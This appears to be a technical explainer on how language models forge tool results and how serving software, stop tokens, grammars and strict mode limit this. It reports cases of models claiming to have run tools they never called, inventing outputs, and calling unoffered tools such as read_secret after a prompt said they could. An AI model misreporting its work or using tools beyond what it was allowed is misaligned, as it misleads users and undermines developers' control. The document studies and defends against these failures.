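The serving software can also block a token by setting its logit to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the token's probability becomes exactly zero, and the remaining probabilities grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p_k), where p_k is the blocked token's original probability, so that they still add up to 1. The model then can't write that token, whatever its training or the prompt, as long as the server applies the rule at every step.

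Suppressing a token does little harm when the model never needs to write it. The Gemma 4 settings on Ollama suppress two tokens, identified only by number. Because Mistral AI uses separate control tokens for calls and results, a developer could ban the result tokens without interfering with calls. Llama 3.1's header tokens are also reasonable candidates for suppression, because the template supplies the header before the model starts to reply.

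A ban won't work for a token that the model has to write:

- Without the observation token, GLM could not signal the end of a call, and the bursts of repeated calls might return.
- Without the start token, gpt-oss could not move from its private note to a call.
- Gemma 4 has to write the token that opens a result, so a developer could ban only the closing token. The model could still make up a temperature after the opening one.

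Gemma 4's settings instead make the token that opens a tool result a stop token. The Ollama file lists token 50 among the stop tokens, and in a log from a smaller Gemma 4 model, which ericxhc posted in *Weird result with gemma-4-E4B-i1-GGUF:Q4_K_M with llama.cpp*, token 50 is the result opener.

Even a harmless ban on the result marker blocks only one token ID. Suppose the software fails to stop generation after a call, and the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the result marker and 10 percent to "20". Banning the marker makes "20" certain, so the model still forges a result, but without the marker that would have made it easy to find.

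The model can also spell out the marker in ordinary characters. If the harness saves the reply as text and later encodes it with a tokenizer that recognises the spelling, the banned token appears in the next request. Gemma 4's tokenizer seems to convert spelled-out markers this way.

Blocking tokens that the model would normally write can cause worse problems. In *tool_choice*, a bug report about GLM-5.2, the reporter required the model to make a tool call, and vLLM applied a grammar that allowed only text matching the tools' descriptions. The model tended to write a special token that the grammar didn't allow, probably one connected with its private reasoning. Some requests ended in a server error, while others with more complex tools never finished.

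The report attributes the endless requests to a lack of allowed tokens that the model was likely to produce. That can't be the whole explanation, because a sampler can choose an allowed token however low its probability. The model may have kept producing allowed but useless text. The reporter avoided both failures by making tool calls optional.

Developers who use a model through an API may not be able to set a ban. The usual control is logit_bias, which adds a chosen number to a token's logit. In August 2025, Microsoft listed it among the settings its reasoning models did not support. A reply in *Best way to finetune for structured final output*, a forum thread about a small tool-use model, notes that such methods enforce structure without teaching the model the right behaviour.

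### Markers that models have written

The clearest recorded cases of a model writing the result marker are intentional. In a run printed in Google's function-calling guide, Gemma 4 could generate up to 256 new tokens but stopped right after writing the token that opens a result. If the template can also write this token, it may appear twice. In *Preserve the correct ordering of content and tool calls*, yzong-rh proposed a change to Gemma 4's template that avoids a duplicate.

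GLM-4.5 had a related problem. laocheyujie (2025) changed how Swift encodes training records so that models like GLM-4.5 would not produce the observation token followed immediately by the user token when a conversation ended in a call. This probably happened because the template added its usual closing token after another token had already ended the turn. A model trained on such records would learn to write a result marker with no result after it.

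In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer described an agent that worked well when a question needed only a couple of tool calls. When a question needed about five or more, the agent sometimes wrote a raw Harmony call that the software took for the final answer. After weeks of work, the developer had not found the cause. The text was a tool request rather than a forged result, but the case shows that the format can break down late in a run that began correctly.

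ericxhc got an endless repetition of a placeholder token from a compressed copy of Gemma 4 on a Mac, whatever settings the program used. The placeholder's name marks it as unused, so it was presumably almost never a target in training. ericxhc suspected the computer but had no diagnosis. A fault in the compressed weights or in the program could produce such output however thoroughly the original model had learned to avoid the token. The gradient argument applies only if the software runs the trained model correctly.

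None of these reports describes a model with a dedicated result marker, such as Mistral's, writing the marker unprompted and then inventing a result. Such cases may be rare, but some serving software would also hide them. vLLM's code for Harmony assumes that any message in the model's output whose author is not the assistant came from a tool, and discards it. If gpt-oss wrote a forged message from functions.get_weather and then answered the user, vLLM would remove the forged message and return the answer.

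## Stopping generation after the call

vLLM's Harmony code removes a forged message but not the answer based on it. Ending generation as soon as the call is complete prevents both. The model may give a made-up temperature a probability of 99 percent, but the sampler never draws from that distribution, and the next text in the sequence is whatever the harness puts there.

The serving software must recognise where the call ends. It can watch for a stop token, which the model writes at the end of a call, or for a stop string, which is text such as "Observation:" that usually comes next. These simple checks often fail because someone left the stop token's ID out of a configuration file or because a provider no longer accepts the stop setting.

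### Tokens that end a call

After the model writes each token, the software checks whether it is a stop token and, if so, ends generation. According to the documentation for Forgather, a toolkit for training models, Hugging Face's Transformers library checks only whether the newest token's ID exactly matches that of a stop token. Without any stop tokens, the model keeps writing until it reaches the maximum length.

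Formats differ in whether a call has its own closing token. Mistral's models end a call with the end-of-sequence token, which also ends an ordinary answer. Llama 3.1 ends a finished reply with one token but uses another, eom_id ("end of message"), when it has called a built-in tool and needs the output. Forgather's example stop list for Llama 3 chat models includes eom_id as token number 128008.

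Harmony also has separate tokens for the end of a final answer and the end of a call. A third token ends messages such as the private note before a call. The software must not stop generation at this token, because the model still has more to write.

Mistral's choice of the end-of-sequence token is harder to get wrong. If a server's stop list lacked that token, every chat would run on, and someone would notice within minutes. A missing eom_id or Harmony call-closing token can go unnoticed for weeks because it causes no trouble until someone gives the model a tool.

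Stopping also requires the model to write the token. Suppose it does so after 999 of every 1,000 calls. If the token is in S, the server stops generation those 999 times, and only the model's training discourages a forged result in the remaining case. If the token is missing from S, the model can keep generating after all 1,000 calls. The GLM-Air model that wrote up to 283 calls in one turn was an extreme case of failing to write the stop token.

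Settings meant for other purposes can also disable the stop check. In one version of its stop-checking code, vLLM skips every stop check until the output reaches a minimum length that the developer can set. A call for Tokyo's weather might take 30 tokens, so a minimum of 100 would keep the model writing past the end of the call. Another setting makes vLLM ignore the end-of-sequence token, which for a Mistral model would also remove the stop after a call.

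### The number missing from gpt-oss

The gpt-oss-120b stop list that lacked the call-closing token contained only the token that ends a final answer and a general end-of-text token. dkundel-openai and Cuenca, in *Configure |call| as an EOS token*, added the call-closing token, number 200012. hammadtime and Zloi, in *Adding missing `<tool>` token to generation_config.json for vLLM*, made the same fix for another model, whose list had the same two tokens and also lacked 200012.

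Some users wanted the repair undone. In a discussion on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b page, one user had asked for the weather in San Francisco and Japan. The model's private reasoning included a plan for two calls, but the server returned only the one for San Francisco because it now stopped at the first call-closing token. With the August 2025 settings, the user had received answers for both places. Another user traced the difference to the commit that added 200012.

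A third user posted raw output from a server that did not stop generation after the call. The question was about the resistance of a copper wire and an aluminium wire. The model wrote and closed a proper call for copper. It then wrote the arguments for aluminium under a damaged header with no function name, closed that too, and began explaining to the user how to work out the resistance of a wire.

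In the post, the model moves straight from its calls to an answer before either function has returned anything. The post breaks off before the answer gives any figure, so it doesn't show whether the model invented one. The model wrote no message under a tool's name, so software that looked for forged authors would have found nothing wrong.

Another participant pointed to a report about the Harmony library in which gpt-oss wrote a tool call and then invented content after it. The participant guessed that OpenAI had added the stop to prevent this. Two developers later removed the stop by taking 200012 off the list. This restored parallel calls, but the model seemed to hallucinate, and it often overflowed its context window on a standard function-calling benchmark. The developers suspected that endless tool calls or hallucination caused the overflows, but they posted no outputs to confirm it.

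Losing parallel calls is a smaller problem than forging results. The harness can run the San Francisco call and return its result, and the model can make the Japan call in the next request. This takes longer, and the model might omit the second call.

Mistral's format could avoid the choice because it puts calls in a JSON list, so a model can call the tool for both places before it writes the one token that ends the message. In Harmony, each call has its own closing token, and the users found no token that marks the end of a batch of calls.

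The Harmony code in vLLM includes a function that gets the stop tokens from the format's own library instead of a settings file that somebody has to edit by hand. The people who define the call-closing token can then also add it to the list of stop tokens.

### Stop strings

A text loop has no reserved token at the end of a call, so the developer chooses a stop string instead. As the model generates text, the software searches the decoded output for that string and cuts the output off there. In an example from *Models*, a reference page for Hugging Face's agent framework smolagents, a user writes "Ok!", the developer sets "great" as the stop string, and the model's reply comes back as "What a".

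For the Tokyo question, the usual stop string is "Observation:", which the model would write at the start of a forged result. This is a weaker signal than a call-closing token because it ends generation only if the model writes that particular string. A call-closing token marks the end of the call, whatever the model might have written next.

A stop string works only if the model writes it exactly. Supermodel Tools' *_stop()* reproduces the relevant function from LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. LangChain's text loop registers two stop strings, one with "Observation:" at the start of a line and one with a tab before it. Neither string stops a model that writes "Result:" or "observation:", or that puts asterisks around the word to make it bold.

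A developer could catch the bold version by leaving the line break out of the stop string, but this would also cut off legitimate answers that contain the heading "Observation:", such as a school lab report. Listing many variants isn't always possible either, because OpenAI matches each stop string exactly and accepts at most four.

A model can also skip the observation and go straight from the action to "Final Answer:", in which case a stop string of "Observation:", however it is spelled, won't stop generation. A better stop string marks the end of the call, such as a closing tag that the prompt tells the model to write after every action. This works as long as the model follows the instruction.

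### APIs that reject stop strings

In February 2025, a smolagents user called karmatarap asked an agent running on OpenAI's o1-mini, through Microsoft's Azure service, for the 118th Fibonacci number. The request failed with an error that the model did not support the "stop" parameter, which karmatarap hadn't set. In the bug report, *AzureOpenAIServerModel Sends Unsupported 'stop' Parameter for o1-mini*, another contributor, vladiliescu, found that the agent was passing stop strings to the model automatically, and expected the same error from OpenAI's own service. karmatarap worked around the problem by deleting the parameter before sending the request.

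Version 1.14.0 of smolagents adopted much the same solution. The release notes list it as "Skip unsupported stop parameter for reasoning models" and don't mention a replacement for the stop. Before the change, a developer who used o1-mini got an error. Afterwards the agent worked, but OpenAI's server no longer cut off the output where a forged result might begin. Unless the framework cuts off the output itself, the agent could now fail in a way that is easy to miss.

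NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling what language models do, also drops the parameter for OpenAI's o-series and for GPT-5 and later models, because most of them reject it.

Like o1-mini, o3 and o4-mini don't support stop strings, according to *Class CompletionCreateParams.Stop* in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library. Developers on OpenAI's forum later reported the same error from GPT-5.1, in *Stop sequence doesn't work with gpt-5.1-chat-latest*, and from GPT-5.4, in *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?*. GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 had accepted the stop parameter. OpenAI's newer Responses interface doesn't have one. A developer confirmed this in *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?* after finding that the company's help pages were out of date.

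A reply in the GPT-5.1 thread recommended using tool calls or cutting the text on the client's side. In a text loop, cutting the text is a reasonable substitute for a stop on the server. The harness finds the first complete action in the output, discards everything after it and runs the tool. The model still generates the forged weather report, and the developer still pays for those tokens, but the report never enters the next request. The protection is as good as a stop on the server, provided the harness hasn't already streamed the discarded text to the user.

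### Thirteen models without a stop

Gurram's text loop had neither protection, so a model could answer straight after writing an action, before the tool ran. He ran every model at temperature 0, where the sampler always picks the most likely token. The forged answers therefore consisted of the most likely tokens, and filtering out unlikely ones would not have prevented them.

The table shows how often each model forged a result. The fourth column gives the share under Gurram's automatic rule, and the last column gives the share when GPT-4.1-mini judged the runs with no tool call.

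| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Forged, by rule | Forged, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 14.0% |
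| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The judge's count moves Gemini 2.0 Flash well ahead of Hermes 3. The judge also flagged about 96 percent of the runs that the rule flagged, so the two differ mainly in the runs that the rule missed. Gurram had no human labels for these runs and treats the judge's figures as provisional.

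These runs came from an experiment on a different question, how much one wrong argument spoils an answer. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The replacement should hardly affect the forgery counts, because a run without a call had no argument to replace. A separate check of the logs supports this. Gemini 2.0 Flash forged results in 51 percent of runs both with and without the wrong argument, and for each of the other models that Gurram ran both ways, the two shares differed by less than five percentage points.

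Models that made fewer calls generally forged more results, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but a missing call did not always lead to a forgery. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 runs, and the judge counted only 29 of them as forged. GPT-4.1-mini made no call in 30 runs, and 28 were counted as forged. The rule does not count refusals, empty answers, placeholders or statements of what the model intends to do as forgeries, and these probably make up most of the remaining runs without a call.

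GPT-4o made a call in all 50 of its runs, although nothing in the harness would have stopped it from continuing to write. Some models evidently have a strong tendency to end their output after an action. But 50 runs are too few to measure that tendency well, and Gurram's interval for GPT-4o's forgery rate extends to 7.1 percent.

Gurram suggests three remedies: native function calling, a stop after the action, and a parser that rejects a final answer when it follows an action that hasn't run. He did not test how much any of them reduces forgery. The usual "Observation:" stop string might have helped less than one would expect, because it would never have appeared in outputs that went straight from an action to a final answer. Gurram does not report how many of the outputs that combined an action with a final answer also contained an invented observation in between. A stop at the end of the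 action, or the stricter parser, would have handled these outputs with or without an invented observation.

A developer might not notice a missing stop, because ordinary scoring can mark forged answers as correct. On the runs without a wrong argument, a simple text comparison accepted 63.4 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers because they mentioned the right city or event. Gurram's stricter check, which compared the calls and the reported values with what the tools should have returned, accepted 5.6 percent. The model also ran so few tools that there was seldom a call for a wrong argument to affect, so in an earlier version of the analysis it seemed to reject 95 percent of the wrong arguments.

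Using real tools instead of simulated ones made little difference overall in Gurram's small comparison, except with GPT-4.1, whose forgery rate was 23.8 percent with simulated tools and 15 percent with real ones. Across the four models, 33 pairs of runs had different outcomes. In 23 of those pairs, the model chose to call a tool in only one of the two runs, a difference that arose before any tool ran. That looks more like ordinary variation between runs than an effect of the tools. The comparison used only OpenAI models and a different set of tasks, so it gives limited support to the rates in the table.

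### The same model with native function calling

Gurram compares the text loop with native function calling for only one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its recorded call rate was 61 percent with the text loop and 93.5 percent with native function calling, but part of this gap may come from how the harness counted calls. The harness did not count an action if a final answer in the same output overrode it, so Qwen may have written actions in far more than 61 percent of its text-loop runs. Nobody can check this, because Gurram did not keep step-by-step logs for the open-weight models.

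Native calling also changes several things at once. The server ends generation after the call, the model writes the call in a format it learned in training, and the model is given the parameters each tool takes. Gurram's prompt gave only the tools' names and descriptions. Adding the parameters alone to the text loop raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on runs without a wrong argument from 28.2 to 54.5 percent.

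The comparison counts calls rather than forged results, but it does limit how often the model could have forged a result without making any call. In the text loop, the judge found forged results in 52 of Qwen's 78 runs without a call, or 26 percent of all 200 runs. Under native calling, only 6.5 percent of runs had no call, so at most 6.5 percent could contain this kind of forgery. The figures don't show how often the model made one genuine call and then invented a second result, because such a run would count as a run with a call.

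The Qwen model was also a compressed build from before 2026, so it is a poor guide to how much a current model would gain from native calling. A researcher could separate the effect of the stop from the effect of the format by giving a current model the same tasks and tool descriptions under both interfaces, turning the stop on and off in each, and counting the forged results.

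## What a function-calling API enforces

With native function calling, the API returns each call as a separate record, and the application sends each result back in its own record. The model can't write these result records, which rules out one kind of forgery. But the server still builds the call records from the model's text, and it can't check whether the results it receives are real.

### The Tokyo request, field by field

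In Anthropic's current interface, the Tokyo question takes four steps. The identifiers here are shorter than real ones.

1. The application sends the question and a definition of get_weather. The definition gives the tool's name, a description and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types.
2. The API returns a message containing a call record: `{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_01A", "name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "Tokyo"}}`. The message's stop reason is "tool_use", so the application knows it has something to run.
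3. The application runs the function and sends back the conversation with a new record: `{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01A", "content": "20 degrees, sunny"}`.
4. The API returns Claude's answer, this time with the stop reason "end_turn".

OpenAI's Responses interface works the same way but uses different names. The call is a function_call record with a call_id, and the client returns a function_call_output record with the same call_id.

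| Field | Who fills it in | What the API can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's name, description and schema | The developer | Whether the schema is valid |
| Text of the reply | The model | Nothing about its truth |
| Name and arguments of a call | The model | In strict mode, whether they fit the tool's definition |
| Identifier of a call | The server or the model, depending on the format | Whether the result repeats it |
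| Stop reason | The server | Not applicable |
| Content of a client's result | The client | Its form |
| Error flag on a client's result | The client | Nothing about its truth |
| Result of a provider-run tool | The provider | Whether the client sends it back unchanged |

If Claude made up a temperature in step 2, the application would receive it as text, not as a tool_result record. A program that takes temperatures only from its own result records would ignore it, but a person reading the reply would not.

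The API checks the form of what the client returns. Anthropic's API rejects a message that puts text before a tool_result. It also rejects a result with a missing or wrong identifier, according to promptdojo's *agent loops*, a third-party tutorial. The content is optional, so an empty result is valid.

The client also decides whether to flag a result as an error. In Anthropic's example, the weather service is down, the client returns the connection error with the flag set, and Claude apologises and suggests trying again later. A poorly written client might catch the same error and return an empty result without the flag. The call would then appear to have succeeded but returned no weather data. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found models stating a value anyway in a similar situation.

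### Tools that the provider runs

Some tools run on the provider's servers. When Claude looks up the weather with Anthropic's web search, for example, the client receives the call, the search results and the answer in one assistant message. Google Cloud's *Web search*, a guide to the same feature on Google's platform, annotates such a message. The API detects the stop sequence after the call, identifies the tool as one that runs on the server, and carries out the search. It then appends the results to the original request and starts a second sampling run, which produces the answer. The assistant message therefore contains search results that the model didn't write.

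In Anthropic's legacy format, the developer had to send a similar stop sequence with the request, and nothing else ensured that Claude stopped after a call. For tools that the provider runs, the API now handles both the stop and the result.

A tool call and its result don't always have separate records. *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, shows that OpenAI's file search puts both in a single `file_search_call` record, with fields for the queries, a status and the passages found.

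Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a check that ordinary client results don't have. Each search result includes an encrypted copy of its content, which the client must send back to continue the conversation. The API decrypts the copy to restore the results in Claude's context and rejects the request if the encrypted text is missing or altered. A client therefore can't change the search results undetected, although Claude can still misreport them.

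A call record doesn't prove that a tool has run, even if the provider runs that tool. If Claude calls a web search and one of the developer's own tools at the same time, the API returns both calls but doesn't run the search until the next request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the only sign of this is a search call with no matching result. An application that counts search calls would therefore include a search that hasn't run yet.

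A search can also take place without appearing in the response. When Claude runs searches from inside its own code, the developer can ask the API to omit those calls and their results. Failed searches are also easy to overlook, because the API reports them inside a response with the normal success code.

### When the parser misses a call

A parser produces each call record by recognising a pattern in the model's output. If the model departs from the pattern, the parser may pass the call on as ordinary prose. No tool runs, and the turn can end as though the model had finished.

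*Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes an agent that returned raw calls as its final answer. The developer eventually traced the fault to Harmony's channels, which are labels on the model's messages. Private reasoning and calls to OpenAI's built-in tools belong in the analysis channel, while calls to a developer's own functions belong in the commentary channel. The model sometimes wrote a call to the developer's search function in the analysis channel, and the parser didn't recognise it.

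In the posted run, the user asked what had changed since version 8.0 of a product. The agent searched the manual for the release notes of versions 8.5 and 9.0, among other steps. Its "final answer" was a request to search for version 10.0.

When a reply has no call record, the developer's workaround searches it for text that looks like a Harmony call. It turns that text into a call record with a new random identifier and clears the visible reply. This let the agent continue, but the parser is so lenient that if a user asked how Harmony works and the model quoted a sample call, the workaround would probably run it.

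Others in the thread had the same problem, and one reported that a newer version of LangChain hadn't fixed it. They disagreed about whether LangChain or the model caused it. Both seem to have contributed, since the model broke the format and LangChain had no way to handle that.

A larger failure affected Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to reproduce Moonshot's own results on a benchmark of 4,000 requests. On Moonshot's API, 1,286 requests ended in a tool call, and every call was valid. On vLLM, only 248 did, and 218 of those calls were valid. vLLM also ended 3,705 requests, about 1,000 more than Moonshot's API, with the finish reason "stop", which normally marks a complete reply.

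The investigation found three causes, two of them in the prompt:

- vLLM left out the tokens that open the assistant's message. Kimi's template had a setting to add them but did not declare it by name, and vLLM drops undeclared settings for security reasons. The model then continued the conversation in plain text, as Hugging Face warns can happen.
- vLLM converted empty messages in the history into a list structure that Kimi's template didn't expect. The template printed the list's raw code into the prompt.
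- vLLM's parser was too strict about identifiers. Kimi writes its own, in the form "functions.search:2". When the history contained identifiers in another style, the model sometimes wrote just "search:2". The parser looked for the missing full stop, hit an error and threw away a call that was otherwise valid.

Moonshot's API avoids the identifier problem by renaming old identifiers before the model reads them. In Kimi's format, an identifier is text that the model writes and software uses to match a result to a call, so it proves little about whether the result is genuine.

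After the fixes, the model triggered 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid according to the post's results table, though the figure in the post's text is 971. The table also lists an "overall success rate" of 99.925 percent, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed. The finish reasons from the first, broken run also add up to 3,997, so a developer who monitored only completed requests would have seen no difference between the two runs.

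vLLM's post counts calls, not forged results. In the thousand or so extra replies that ended in "stop", no tool had run, so any tool result they reported would have been forged. The post doesn't say how many did this.

In most of the remaining errors, Kimi called a tool that appeared in the chat history but not in the current request, such as an image generator. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can choose. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

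### Constrained decoding and strict mode

The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which extends the token ban described earlier to every token that couldn't continue a valid output at that step.

Suppose get_weather accepts only a location, and the model has written `{"location": "Tokyo"`. It assigns 80 percent probability to the closing brace and 20 percent to a comma, which would start another argument. The schema allows no other argument, so the comma's probability falls to zero and the brace's rises to 100 percent.

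Ronacher faced almost exactly this choice in July 2026. Pi, a coding harness, has an edit tool that takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes added fields that weren't in the schema, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase". The replacement was usually correct, but Pi rejected the call because of the extra field and asked the model to try again.

Ronacher couldn't reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file, but when he continued a long session that another user had recorded, Opus 4.8 failed in about 20 percent of attempts. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the rate, and strict mode, which constrains the arguments to the schema, eliminated the fault in his runs. He doesn't give the number of attempts, and one session isn't enough to tell how common the fault is.

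Sonnet 5 also added fields, but older Claude models didn't. Ronacher suspects Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding harness, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler schema, and Claude Code silently discards fields it doesn't recognise. A model that added an extra field there could still complete the task and earn the reward, so training would do little to discourage extra fields. This explanation fits the evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can check it.

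A learned convention can evidently weaken from one model version to the next, even as the models get better at the task. It can also hold in a short conversation but fail in a long one. A constraint on the sampler doesn't depend on what the model learned.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* states that the constraint guarantees that the arguments match the schema and the tool's name is always valid. For example, a booking tool that needs a number of passengers gets 2, never "two". The guarantee does not cover the tool's result or anything the model writes about it. Claude could make a valid call for Tokyo's temperature, receive 20 degrees and report 17. It could also report 17 without making a call, since strict mode alone doesn't require one.

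Nor does a valid call have to be a sensible one. vLLM's documentation promises "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

Developers also need to check whether strict mode is on. OpenAI's Responses API tries to apply it by default, but if it can't adapt the tool's schema, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool as not strict in its response. OpenAI's older Chat Completions API leaves strict mode off unless the developer asks for it. vLLM always constrains calls when the developer requires one. When the model can choose whether to call a tool, vLLM constrains the arguments only if at least one tool has strict mode on. Otherwise, the model's output is unconstrained and the parser extracts any calls it finds.

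Strict mode can slow requests and limit the number of tools. Czapla (2026) tested it on Anthropic's API in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, a post for the research lab Answer.AI. The first request with a single strict tool took about half a minute longer while the server compiled the schema. With 15 tools, compilation took a minute and replies took twice as long. The API refused more than 20 strict tools. Ronacher presumes that limits of this kind are why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode.

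These drawbacks don't seem to be inherent in the method. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes a constrained-decoding library that adds almost no delay, partly because it reuses the pieces that different tool schemas share. In MLC's tests with four models, all calls matched their schemas and were correct more often, especially those from smaller models. But MLC recommends the library for enforcing format, not for changing a reply's meaning.

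### Grammars for a whole reply

A grammar can specify the format of a call's arguments, as well as which kinds of message the model may write, in what order and with which markers. XGrammar-2 expresses these rules as structural tags.

In MLC's example for DeepSeek-V4, the model can write any reasoning until it produces the marker that ends it. It can then write ordinary text, but once it writes the marker that opens a call, everything up to the closing marker must be a valid call to get_weather. The grammar also excludes the reasoning markers from everything after the reasoning. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* explains that a tag can refer to markers that have no normal text form, so the grammar can include reserved tokens.

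XGrammar-2 includes ready-made grammars for gpt-oss, DeepSeek-V4 and other models. According to XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning*, each grammar describes the model's full output, including reasoning and plain text. vLLM and several other serving programs have integrated XGrammar-2.

For gpt-oss, such a grammar could prevent the model from writing a message from functions.get_weather, which a token ban can't do. It would allow Harmony's start token but require the next word to be "assistant". A similar rule could keep calls to the developer's functions out of the analysis channel, where the LangChain agent's calls wrongly ended up. MLC doesn't report testing either use.

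A model can still forge a tool result in the part of the reply where the grammar allows any text. It could write "The weather service reports 17 degrees in Tokyo." In the DeepSeek-V4 example, it could also write a complete tool_result block, because DeepSeek marks results with plain text and the grammar excludes only the reasoning markers. A developer could add the result tag to the exclusions but could not exclude every possible sentence about the weather.

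A grammar must also allow every marker the model needs, or requests can fail with an error, as they did in the GLM-5.2 bug report *tool_choice*.

A missing grammar may produce no error. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving models, supports structural tags for only some model formats. For the rest, according to NVIDIA's *Structural tag*, it accepts the request and falls back to best-effort parsing, so a developer could wrongly believe the model was constrained.

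### Tools that nobody offered

A similar but more alarming case than Kimi's calls to missing tools occurred at Answer.AI. Czapla was using Claude 4.5 in solveit, the lab's coding environment, when the model called add_msg, a function he hadn't offered it. The API returned an ordinary call record. The harness then found a function of that name and ran it, and a new note appeared on the screen.

Access control failed here because the harness looked up the function name among all the functions it could run, instead of only those it had offered to the model. The result was not forged, since the tool ran and its output was genuine.

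Czapla then reproduced the problem with the harness's check switched off. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 only read_url, a tool for reading web pages, but told it that it could also use read_secret. Claude agreed that it had both tools and called read_secret when asked. The behaviour was fragile. Adding an exclamation mark after "You can use read_secret" made Claude decline, and changing the name of an imported module made it call the tool again. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the call about half the time. Newer Claude models have since replaced both models, and a few hand-picked prompts are weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

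Constrained decoding prevented GPT-5.2 from calling any tool except read_url. When asked to add a message, it made useless read_url calls instead of an unauthorised call. In one run, it called read_url with an empty address. In another, it fetched example.com nine times, then reported that it hadn't completed the task.

Czapla wants providers to check tool names before they return a call. Until they do, the harness can compare each name with the list of tools it sent in that request, which takes a few lines of code. Anthropic's strict mode provides the same guarantee on the server.

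### Results without proof

A client doesn't normally have to prove that the result it returns is real. The tool runs on the client's side, where the provider can't observe it. OpenAI accepts a string in any format. The horoscope function in its sample code returns the same prediction for every sign, and Anthropic's sample code answers every shell command with the same line about a Linux machine. Both are placeholders, but the APIs treat them like any other result. If a faulty harness copied the model's own guess into a tool_result record, the API would accept that too.

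The client also supplies the earlier conversation, including the model's messages. OpenAI's reference describes assistant messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model".

Czapla used this freedom to test Gemini and Grok. He made up a history in which the model had called add_msg with the text "hello" and received the status "ok", with the identifier "1" linking the two records. He then asked for a second message. Grok 4.1 Fast called add_msg immediately, and two Gemini 3 models did so after a further prompt, although read_url was the only tool the request offered. Grok's closing summary cited the invented "ok" as confirmation that the first message had gone through. GPT-5.2, given the same history, also reported that "hello" had been added.

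## Forged results that need no marker

Czapla himself put the false "ok" in a proper result record in his invented history. A model can't write to those records, but it can still mislead a user by putting a made-up result in the ordinary text of its reply, or by imagining one in its private reasoning and then treating it as fact. Most of the barriers described so far act on markers and records, so they have little effect on either.

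### Four ways to forge a result in plain text

A model can imitate a genuine result most closely by spelling out the marker in ordinary tokens. In Mistral's format, it would type the marker's name as it appears in the documentation, a bracket and a few letters at a time, and then `{"content": "17 degrees, light rain"}`. A person reading the output couldn't tell it from a genuine result. A ban on the result marker doesn't affect this block, because it contains no reserved token. Training also does little to prevent it, because the loss lowers the probability of the reserved token, while the model still needs brackets and letters for other text. A stop string could end generation there, but only if the developer had listed that exact spelling. A function-calling API passes the block on as ordinary text.

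A model can also forge a result by imitating a programming tutorial. Suppose a user supplies a week of Tokyo temperatures and asks the model to run a script that averages them. The model writes the script and, without running it, adds a second code block headed "Output" that contains the number 17.2. The block uses no tool syntax, so a grammar that excludes every result tag would still allow it. Developers can't sensibly forbid such blocks, because a tutor often needs to show what a script should print. The model could legitimately predict the result by writing "This should print 17.2", but it forges a result when it puts the number under "Output" in reply to a request to run the script.

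A model can forge a tool result in ordinary prose by writing "I ran it and got 42" when it ran nothing. No rule about tokens could block that sentence without also blocking honest reports. Fine-tuning makes the sentence more likely, because training records of honest runs include it just after the tool result, and the model is trained to produce it even though the usual mask excludes the result from the loss. From such records, the model has to learn both how to word a report and that a report needs a result before it. Records in which the assistant lacks a suitable tool and says so would teach the need for a result more directly.

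The made-up result may also start in the model's private reasoning. *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The user asked for Apple's current stock price, and the model had no tools. In its reasoning, it decided to use get_stock_price, considered whether that tool was available and wrongly concluded that it was. It then gave the user a price of $193.67. The model never wrote a call, so no stop rule or argument schema applied, and a grammar will normally allow any text in the reasoning. The answer doesn't mention a tool either, so for a user who can't see the reasoning, the price's precision is the only hint that it should have come from a lookup.

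In 16.7 percent of trials in that experiment, Qwen3 claimed to have used a tool it had not called. Llama 4 Scout had the same rate, although the author counts the Llama models as having passed. With 6 to 14 trials per condition, 16.7 percent means one or two runs, so the example is more informative than the rate.

*Critical "Execution Hallucination" in Gemini API Shell-Tool Integration*, by TrentTompkins, describes a similar gap between reasoning and action in Gemini 1.5, an old model that Google no longer supports. The model had a tool for running shell commands and used it to open the Windows calculator. With longer commands, such as database updates, it planned the call in its reasoning, sent nothing and told the user that the job was done. When TrentTompkins showed it the empty log, the model agreed that it was "hallucinating the execution and result". That admission is poor evidence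 about the cause, because the model was mostly repeating the diagnosis it had just read.

Stopping generation after the call helps only when the model writes a proper call and would otherwise go on to write an "Output" block or a sentence about the result.

### From o3 to Claude Mythos

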